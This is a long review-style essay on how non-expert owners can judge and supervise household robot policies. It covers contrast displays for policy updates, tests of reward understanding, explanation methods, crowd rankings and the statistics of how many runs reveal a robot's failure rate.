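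Averaged over all boards, the contrast group was correct significantly more often than every other group. The gap was largest when the update had made the policy worse overall, with 72.7% of choices correct in the contrast group and 42.0% in the same-board group (p = 0.0002). The same-board group did better on the corrected board itself. When an update had helped there, 89.8% of their choices were correct, compared with 77.7% in the contrast group (p = 0.004).

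The reported percentages and test statistic for the harmful updates match 56 correct choices out of 77 in one group and 29 out of 69 in the other. These counts are convincing evidence of a gap between the groups. The observed gap is 31 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 46. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the test treats each choice as independent and one person could contribute several. The groups also did not judge identical updates, because each choice determined which policy the next update started from.

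### Do people assume that feedback helps?

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result for the same board to people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. They cite earlier research in which people trusted automated systems too much, or kept trusting a system after an update whether or not it had improved. Consistent with this explanation, people in their same-board group accepted 58% of the updates that had made the policy worse overall, despite the warning.

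But some of these people may have read the display correctly. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the policy on the corrected board and 65% improved it over all boards. So at least 9% of updates helped on the corrected board but not overall, which is about a quarter of the 35% that did not help overall. If the same-board group faced a similar mix, even an unbiased person would have accepted those updates, because the new policy was better on the board they were looking at.

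The corrected board was bound to make the update look better than it was, because the program had chosen the new policy for its agreement with corrections made there. Similarly, a reward tuned by trial and error can overfit the few cases its designer tried. The bias would be easier to measure from updates that were visibly worse on the corrected board, but for these Solomon and colleagues report only that the same-board and contrast groups did not differ reliably. The control group can't provide a measure either, because the software adopted every update for them.

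The contrast group also ended up with better policies than two of the other groups, averaging 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Solomon and colleagues report no significant advantage over the same-board group on this measure. Catching more bad updates may therefore have only modestly improved the policies people had after five rounds.

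At the end, participants could let the agent play for a bonus or play themselves. The contrast group chose the agent more often than the random-board group did (p = 0.02), but not significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078), even with one-sided tests. Letting the agent play also makes sense only if it plays better than the person would, and the researchers do not report how well participants would have scored. The contrast group was the only one in which participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not. This is somewhat better evidence that people in that group knew when to delegate.

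Satisfaction ratings poorly predicted which display worked. The three groups that saw demonstrations rated them similarly, at 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for a random one. People in the same-board group agreed most strongly that the display had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, although they were worse at recognising harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both the same board and the contrast board. This seems right for a household robot, because the owner wants to know whether the fault in the kitchen has gone and what has changed in the hall.

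### Choosing a contrast without the true reward

The program found the contrast board by comparing the two policies' scores under the true reward. A program with that information could average each policy's scores over all the boards and keep the better policy, with little need for a person to judge the update. The owner of the cup robot is revising the reward because nobody has written down the right one yet. The result therefore shows that a well-chosen contrast helps people, but not that a system without the true reward could find one.

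Even with the true reward, the board with the largest gap can be misleading. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the other one. The update is better on average, but the contrast board shows only the loss. An owner might want to know about that loss if it involved the stairs, but to decide whether to keep the update, they would also need to know that it happened on one board out of 18.

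DISAGREEMENTS doesn't need the true reward because it uses the policies' own Q-values. This works well when one policy is better than the other, but it can fail after a change to the reward. Suppose the old policy drives the cup robot close past a person and the new one takes a detour. The old policy estimates 0.8 for the state after passing close and 0.5 for the state after the detour, while the new policy estimates 0.5 and 0.8. The two estimates for each state add up to 1.3, so the importance is 0, and the program would put the change the owner asked for at the bottom of its list.

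Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to pick out such cases. Their program treats a disagreement as a matter of preference, and not of ability, if it meets three conditions:

- Both policies strongly favour their own action.
- They rate the state in which they part about equally.
- Each rates its own outcome about as highly as the other rates its own.

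The two versions of the cup robot could meet all three conditions, since each version's rating of its own outcome is 0.8. If the new policy's rating of its own outcome were only 0.3, the program would attribute the disagreement to poorer ability. The program then compares the end states feature by feature and describes the significant differences in a sentence. For the cup robot, the sentence might say that the new policy prefers to end up farther from people.

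An owner could check such a sentence against the change they intended. However, the ratings still come from the policies, and a badly trained policy's rating of its own outcome may be too high. The measure of how strongly a policy favours an action also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes almost any preference look strong.

For a revised reward, a better stand-in might be a set of rewards the owner could plausibly have in mind. Ratner and colleagues' method of inferring a reward from several rooms already produces such a set. In the earlier example, the program had three candidates left for the penalty the owner really wants. The old policy squeezes past people everywhere, while the new one always takes the detour, which loses 2 points in the kitchen and 6 in the hall. The table shows how much better or worse the new policy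 would be than the old one under each candidate.

| True penalty | Probability | Change in the kitchen | Change in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | 67% | +2 | −2 |
| 8 | 10% | +6 | +2 |
| Average | | +1.7 | −2.3 |

The average gap is larger in the hall, so the program would show the owner the detour through the garden. The candidates also differ on whether that detour is an improvement, so asking about it is useful. The owner's answer would narrow down the penalty and settle whether to keep the revision. None of the studies described here has tried this method with users, and the method would miss any change that depends on a feature missing from all the candidates.

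### Comparing groups of runs

Another possible stand-in is a reward learned from the user's comparisons. Usually, the user picks the better of two clips, hundreds of times, and a program fits a reward function to those choices. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard for comparing whole groups of clips.

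The dashboard arranges the agent's recent runs in a circular chart, with similar runs next to each other. Clicking an outer segment selects a whole group, and clicking an inner one selects a single run. The user puts two groups side by side, removes any clips that do not belong and picks the better group. Coloured lines mark earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons on which three copies of the learned reward disagree. If the two groups contain five and eight clips, for example, the program creates eight pairs as training data, using every clip at least once.

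The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* reports that simulated skeletons performed "up to 60% better" when "test subjects" used the dashboard. It mentions that there were few subjects, but not that they were experts. According to the paper, all ten used reinforcement learning in their daily work and had at least a year's experience with it.

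Each expert taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the dashboard and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. Policies trained with the dashboard earned an average reward of 1,043, which is 60.9% more than the average of 648 for pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that this difference is statistically significant. The dashboard produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases.

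The experts also supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% when they judged pairs. One decision about two groups of eight counts as eight preferences, so the increase is smaller than it looks. Participants found the dashboard more efficient but harder to use, and one who did very well with both tools called it more mentally demanding. People without the experts' training might find the chart overwhelming.

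The 69.34% gain in the paper's abstract comes from simulated users on six tasks. These users chose their comparisons by looking up the true reward of each group, so that they covered the whole range from bad runs to good ones. The program that picked the contrast boards had the same advantage. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited all methods to the same number of preferences, the improvement over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

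People use the dashboard to compare runs so that they can teach an agent, and no one in the study was asked to judge an update. It could be adapted to do this by plotting runs from the old and new policies on the same chart in two colours. A group with only old runs would be a behaviour the revision had removed, and a group with only new runs would be one it had introduced. The owner of the cup robot might notice a cluster of trips through the garden even if they hadn't thought to test the hall.

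### When the policy is on a real robot

Solomon and colleagues chose their updates from a set of six competent policies, so no update could leave the agent unable to pick up a ball. A robot that is actually trained on corrections could lose that skill. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies a robot policy that starts from 200 demonstrations and trains further after each user's session of ten attempts. The users are computer scripts, so the paper provides no evidence on what people notice, but its set-up shows two complications.

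Training of this kind can change the robot's movements slightly in every state. If actions are continuous motor commands, the old and new policies will almost never choose exactly the same one, so a program that looks for any difference will find one in nearly every state. The program would have to ignore differences below some threshold or compare only where the two paths end.

Several people, such as the members of a household, may take turns correcting the same robot. Someone who compares this week's policy with last week's may then credit their own corrections with an improvement that somebody else made. To judge the effect of their own corrections, they need to compare the policies saved immediately before and after their session.

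Chance is also a problem on real hardware. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 68% of runs and the new one in 76%, and the owner watches one run of each. There is a 24% chance that only the new policy succeeds, a 16% chance that only the old one does, and a 59% chance that both succeed or both fail. In about 40% of the cases where the results differ, the old policy will look better even though it is worse.

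Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, calculated how many runs it takes to be reasonably sure that one policy is better than another. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run produces too many false positives, because each test is another chance to get one. Their method, STEP, spreads a fixed risk of a false positive, such as 5%, over all the planned runs, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On a towel-folding task, a policy that had trained for longer succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 56% for an earlier version, and STEP needed between 19 and 23 runs of each to confirm the improvement. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of runs, 100 runs of each were not enough to confirm a difference. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would need to plan for about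 500 runs of each.

Few owners would watch 500 runs, but they can get more information from each one by giving partial credit. A robot that does 90% of a job and one that never moves both count as failures if only complete success matters. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total of evidence *X* that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

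$$X_{n+1}=\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\bigr)X_n$$

The scores *r* lie between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. For a 5% risk of a false positive, the evaluator can stop when *X* reaches 20. Suppose the new policy always completes three quarters of a task and the old one completes a quarter. With ξ = 0.5, each pair multiplies *X* by 1.25, so *X* passes 20 after 14 pairs. If only complete success counted, every score would be 0 and *X* would stay at 1.

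In tests on recorded runs of real robots, partial credit reduced the number of runs needed to compare two policies on five tasks from 376 to 286. The cup robot's owner could similarly give each trip partial credit for picking up the cup, delivering it and keeping a metre away from people. But these calculations assume that the situations are a random sample of those the robot will meet. Clips that a program has picked for their contrast are not a random sample, so the owner would have to score ordinary trips as well.

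## How well non-experts judge policies, and how this is measured

Scoring the cup robot's ordinary trips helps only if the owner notices what happens on them. Someone who overlooks half the near misses will compare two policies badly, no matter how many runs they watch. Researchers have tested people's judgement of policies in at least seven ways, but a viewer can do well on most of these tests without understanding the policy.

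| Test | What the viewer does | How to do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the action in a given state | Name the most common action |
| New setting | Predicts whether the robot will succeed there | Always answer "it will fail" if most runs fail |
| Better agent | Picks the better of two policies | Spot one clumsy movement |
| Planted fault | Looks for an error the researchers put in | Report an error every time |
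| Delegation | Decides whether to let the robot act | Trust every robot, when this one is good |
| Reward | States what the robot is trying to achieve | Guess what a sensible robot would want |
| Self-report | Rates their own understanding or trust | There is no right answer to miss |

If the cup robot drives straight on in 90% of states, a viewer who always predicts "straight on" scores 90% without understanding the policy. Researchers can ask about unusual states instead, but the score then measures how well people predict the robot in hard cases, not how often it would surprise them in normal use.

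Picking the better agent takes even less insight. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), seven volunteers compared simulated robots from videos alone. They could rule out very poor policies, such as those that made the robot mostly spin around. But one volunteer judged the remaining robots' speed by how soon a particular robot left the picture, and chose the wrong one because the robots were heading in slightly different directions.

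As in the study of policy updates, whether a person should delegate a task depends on how well they would do it themselves. If the cup robot spills one cup in 20, an owner who spills one in 100 should carry the cup themselves, and an owner with a tremor should probably let the robot do it.

None of these tests measures whether people can repair a policy, but a study with a real robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer. In one condition, the robot acts on the reward it has learned so far, then asks for demonstrations. In another, it first explains which features of the task it is unsure about. The researchers train a new reward on each person's demonstrations and a fixed initial set, then use the true reward to score the paths that the new reward selects. Someone who cannot explain the fault can still score well by demonstrating the right correction. Like the contrast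 boards, this measure needs a true reward, so it works only in a laboratory.

### Four tests of whether people know the reward

Someone who wants to change a reward should know what the current one favours. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose four tests for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose the cup robot's reward has three features, in decreasing order of weight: distance from people, spills and time.

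In the *free response* test, viewers explain in their own words how the robot makes decisions. The researchers list the features each viewer mentions and how the viewer ranks them in pairs, then compare this list *H* with the correct list *R*:

$$FR=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}$$

The cup robot has three features and three rankings, so *R* has six items. A viewer who says that the robot's behavior depends on people and time, and more on people, has named three of the six and scores 0.5. If the viewer also mentions noise, which does not affect the robot's behavior, the score falls to 3/7, or 0.43.

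*Feature sub-selection* uses the same formula, but viewers choose the features from a list that includes irrelevant ones and give each a weight. In *preference elicitation*, they see several paths and pick the best, and the score is the share of correct answers. In the *best demonstration* test, they produce the path they think is best under the robot's reward:

$$BD=1-\frac{R(\xi^{*})-R(\xi^{H})}{R(\xi^{*})}$$

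Here $R(\xi^{*})$ is the reward for the best possible path and $R(\xi^{H})$ is the reward for the viewer's path. If the best path has a reward of 10 and the viewer's has a reward of 8, the score is 0.8.

This formula fails when even the best path has a negative total, as in gridworlds where the robot loses a point for every step. If the best path scores −6 and the viewer's path scores −9, *BD* is 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect answer. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst paths would avoid the problem.

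Sanneman and Shah also add the scores in pairs, then into a total out of 4. The total can hide the distinction that matters most to someone revising a reward, between knowing how features rank and knowing what the robot will do. A viewer may know that distance from people counts for more than time, which is true whether the penalty for passing close is 4 points or 8. But in the hall, where the detour through the garden loses 6 points, the robot squeezes past if the penalty is 4 and takes the detour if it is 8. The viewer could rank the features perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour. It is better to report the scores for features and behaviour separately.

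The proposal distinguishes four sources of difficulty: the number of features, how easy each one is to interpret, the size of the environment, and whether the viewer is doing another task at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments in which people had a higher workload and understood the reward less well when there were more features. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Combining features into broader concepts was the next best approach, and it also reduced workload when the reward was complex.

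Sanneman and Shah expected demonstrations of behaviour to become the better choice as rewards grew more complex, but these results do not support that. However, people who have just read a reward's features and weights have an advantage on tests about them. A reward can also be shown directly only if its features have names.

### Good descriptions, poor predictions

People's descriptions of an agent can improve while their predictions do not. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four parts of the map. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. The participants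 predicted which part it would attack, then saw what it did.

One group saw only the action and its result. Another also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's estimates. To make them, a program changes one property of an object, such as its health, and measures how much the estimate changes. A third group saw *reward bars*, which split each Q-value into the types of reward behind it:

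$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

For example, one bar shows the points the agent predicts it will gain by damaging enemy forts, and another shows the points it predicts it will lose by damaging friendly ones. The agent learns each part separately and uses the sum to choose its actions, so the bars show the numbers it uses. The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

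The bars also revealed a fault that was invisible in the agent's play. The agent greatly overestimated how much it would lose by harming its friends, because it had sometimes attacked them at random during training. After training it avoided attacking them whenever it could, so its actions looked sensible. Only eight participants noticed this overestimate, and all eight had seen the bars.

But the same explanations did not reliably help people predict. At four decision points, at least three quarters of the group without explanations were right. At several others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Accuracy did not improve over the session, though the decisions varied so much in difficulty that gradual learning would have been hard to detect.

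Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers scored the descriptions. The scoring scheme in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) awards 25% for each of four principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, including a preference for large, healthy targets. Yet at one decision point, a participant who saw no explanations correctly predicted the target by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A description can therefore match the designers' intentions and still be wrong about the agent. Someone inspecting a robot is looking for places where its behaviour differs from what was intended, so a test of their understanding should score answers against what the robot does.

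Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. The group that saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Predicting a machine and working with it

Asking viewers to predict what a machine will do makes them think about the machine, but in daily life people are usually thinking about something else. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether results from prediction tests hold when people use a machine's advice to make their own decisions.

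Two experiments used photographs of food instead of a robot. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained each answer either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 workers judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation.

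| Task and explanation | Preferred it | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, similar plates | 62% | 3.55 | 40% |
| Predicting the AI, ingredient list | 38% | 3.40 | 41% |
| Judging the food, similar plates | 37% | 3.44 | 63% |
| Judging the food, ingredient list | 63% | 3.68 | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the explanation that showed similar plates, while those who judged the food preferred the one that listed ingredients. A designer who ran only the prediction test would have chosen the explanation that most people liked less in use. The people who judged the food also trusted the ingredient list more, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it.

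Overall accuracy would have hidden this weakness. When the AI was right, people got 81% of answers right with the ingredient list and 78% with the similar plates, a difference that was not significant. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the list would give better overall accuracy than the similar plates only if the AI was wrong in fewer than one in six answers. A study of robots should therefore report separately how people do when the policy is right and when it is wrong.

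The two experiments differed in other ways, which may explain part of the reversal. For example, the people who predicted the AI's answers saw the true fat content, while those who judged the food did not. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the food. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction test. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. Asking participants in robot studies to comment as they watch may have the same effect.

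Checking a robot's policy before running it in the kitchen is closer to the prediction task, because the owner is paying attention to the robot. When the owner is cooking dinner and the robot carries a hot drink behind them, their situation is more like that of the people judging food. A prediction test may therefore be a fair measure of how well owners inspect a policy but a poor measure of how well they supervise the robot day to day.

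Ratings of trust and preference have the same weakness as the confidence ratings in the household programming study and the satisfaction ratings in the study of policy updates, but they may still be useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a questionnaire about explanations whose scores correlated with measures of how people and agents worked together. Such a correlation can exist even if people prefer the less effective of two particular displays. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a display works, though a questionnaire can help them understand why one failed.

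### Crowds, roboticists and single viewers

Ordinary people can rank robot policies well as a group. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare videos of six vision-language-action policies. The policies ran in simulated scenes that a program had rebuilt from real robot videos, and each pair of clips showed two policies attempting the same task from the same starting point. To take part, workers had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. Before choosing, they also had to describe what each robot had done, which the researchers found made their answers more accurate.

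The workers made 8,749 comparisons, and the resulting ranking of six policies was identical to one from an AI model that scored the robots' progress. Two random rankings would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. The match doesn't show that the ranking is correct, though, because the workers and the model could have made the same mistake.

It also reveals little about how well one person judges. There are 15 possible pairs of policies, so an even split would give about 583 comparisons per pair. If each viewer were right only 55% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still pick the better policy about 99% of the time. The owner of a household robot has no majority vote to correct their mistakes.

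The similarly named *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used physical robots, but its judges were evaluators at seven academic institutions rather than a sample of the public. These evaluators arranged the scenes, chose the tasks and ran the robots themselves. They made 612 comparisons between pairs drawn from seven policies, without knowing which policies they were comparing. They scored each run's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the policy they preferred in each pair.

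The evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Atreya and colleagues see these preferences as useful extra information. For a household robot, they can be a warning sign, because a policy that moves confidently past a person may be less safe than one that hesitates. An interface that records only answers to "Which is better?" cannot distinguish a preference based on progress from one based on how the robot moves.

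### How many runs are enough?

Even a viewer who never misjudges a run can be unlucky in what they see. If a policy fails from a share *p* of its starting states, the chance that *n* random runs all succeed is

$$(1-p)^{n}$$

Suppose the toy-fetching robot always fails when it starts in one particular room out of four. Someone who watches three runs, each starting in a randomly chosen room, has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of missing the fault.

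The same formula gives a limit on how bad a policy can be after a series of successes. The viewer looks for the failure rate at which such a series would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is rough for very few runs but close for about 30 or more.

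| Runs, all successful | Chance of missing a fault in 1 start out of 4 | Chance of missing a fault in 1 start out of 20 | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 21% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.6% | 3% |

Someone who watched ten minutes of animations of the block-sorting robot (about 100) without seeing a failure could conclude that its failure rate in the simulator is at most about 3%. Ten minutes of physical runs (about 12) without a failure would show only that the real failure rate is at most about 22%. Even 3% may be too high, because a robot that makes 20 trips a day would fail more than once every two days at that rate.

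These limits assume that the viewer notices every failure. If the viewer notices only a share *d* of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). With 100 apparently successful runs and a viewer who catches 60% of failures, the failure rate could be as high as 5%. A display that makes failures easier to see therefore reduces the number of runs people need to watch.

### Why selected clips cannot give a failure rate

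The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are a random sample, which clips from HIGHLIGHTS or a contrast display are not. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated runs (2%), and a program selects five clips, three of which show failures. A viewer who takes the clips as typical will think the robot fails 60% of the time. If the program relies on Q-values that are wrong in the dangerous states, it may select no failures, and the robot will appear never to fail.

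Bayes' rule shows why the viewer cannot correct for this:

$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{shown})=\frac{P(\text{shown}\mid\text{fail})\;P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{shown})}$$

In the example, this is 0.15 × 0.02 / 0.005 = 0.6. To work back from 60% to 2%, the viewer would need to know that the program showed 15% of the failures. But anyone who knew that could count the failures directly. Adding more clips chosen by the same rule does not solve the problem until the summary includes nearly every run.

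People can introduce the same bias by hand. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) reports that ten participants compared clips of robot movements produced by a new method with clips of a robot under remote control. They preferred the new method in about 70% of comparisons. Every clip showed a successful run, so the result concerns only the quality of successful movements, and a method that failed in half of its attempts could still have been preferred.

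A display could keep the selected clips, which are good for finding faults, and add a separate row of random runs, labelled as the row to use for judging how often something happens. The program could also print counts, such as "20 of 1,000 simulated runs failed, 14 of them on the porch". Counts alone are not enough, because people who know only a success rate may take control unnecessarily, as some did in the Pong study.

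The program also needs a definition of failure. If this comes from the reward, and the user forgot to penalise trips through the bedroom, the program will count such a trip as a success. Letting the user define what to count, such as every run in which the robot enters the bedroom, would avoid this.

Users should also be able to choose the starting states they want to test. With the toy-fetching robot, four random runs miss the bad room 32% of the time, but one run from each room will always find it if the robot always fails there. The share of these tests that fail can differ from the robot's overall failure rate. If the robot starts on the porch on only 5% of its trips and fails every time, a quarter of the tests will fail even though the robot fails on only 5% of trips. The program can calculate the overall rate by weighting each room's result by how often the robot starts there.

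### From online games to someone's home

Many of the studies used paid online workers, who spent minutes with an agent they would not use again. Others used students, who may be unusually comfortable with screens and simulations. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 78% of participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and about half were studying engineering. The owner of a household robot may have less practice with such displays but knows the house, cares about the outcome and can return to the question the next day. It is unclear whether owners would judge a robot better or worse than these participants.

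The tasks are a more serious obstacle. An agent in a gridworld has a few possible actions, so a prediction is either right or wrong. A robot arm moves continuously, and a useful prediction is about the outcome, such as whether the gripper will knock over the cup. Someone watching a game can also usually see everything that affects the agent's choice, whereas a robot in a kitchen may misread the scene without the viewer knowing. In the block-sorting study, people made most of their wrong predictions in unexpected situations with the real robot.

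Simulated performance also needs to be checked against physical performance. Jangir and colleagues did this for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but one task is very little evidence for a ranking based on 70 simulated scenes. Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that simulators still model fine contact poorly, as when a robot pushes a charger into a socket.

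Accuracy figures from experiments can be especially misleading because failures are often much more common there than they would be at home. Suppose a viewer flags 80% of bad runs and 20% of good ones, which is slightly worse than people managed with the headset in the collision study. If half of the runs are bad, 80% of the viewer's alarms are correct. If only 2% are bad, the share of correct alarms falls to

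$$\frac{0.02\times0.8}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.2}\approx 7.5\%$$

The viewer is no worse at telling good runs from bad, but more than nine in ten of their alarms are now false. An owner who revises the policy after every alarm would mostly change behaviour that was fine.

Findings about how people reason are more likely to carry over to home robots than percentages are. People who watched an agent in the four-room gridworld assumed that if it succeeded in one place, it would succeed elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't assume the same in a real kitchen. Owners may assume it even more strongly, because they see the robot succeed day after day. After 300 trips without a visible failure, an attentive owner could put the failure rate below about 1%. If the owner had stopped watching closely and would have noticed only one in three failures, the limit would be about 3%, and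 it would apply only to the rooms and situations the robot had already met.
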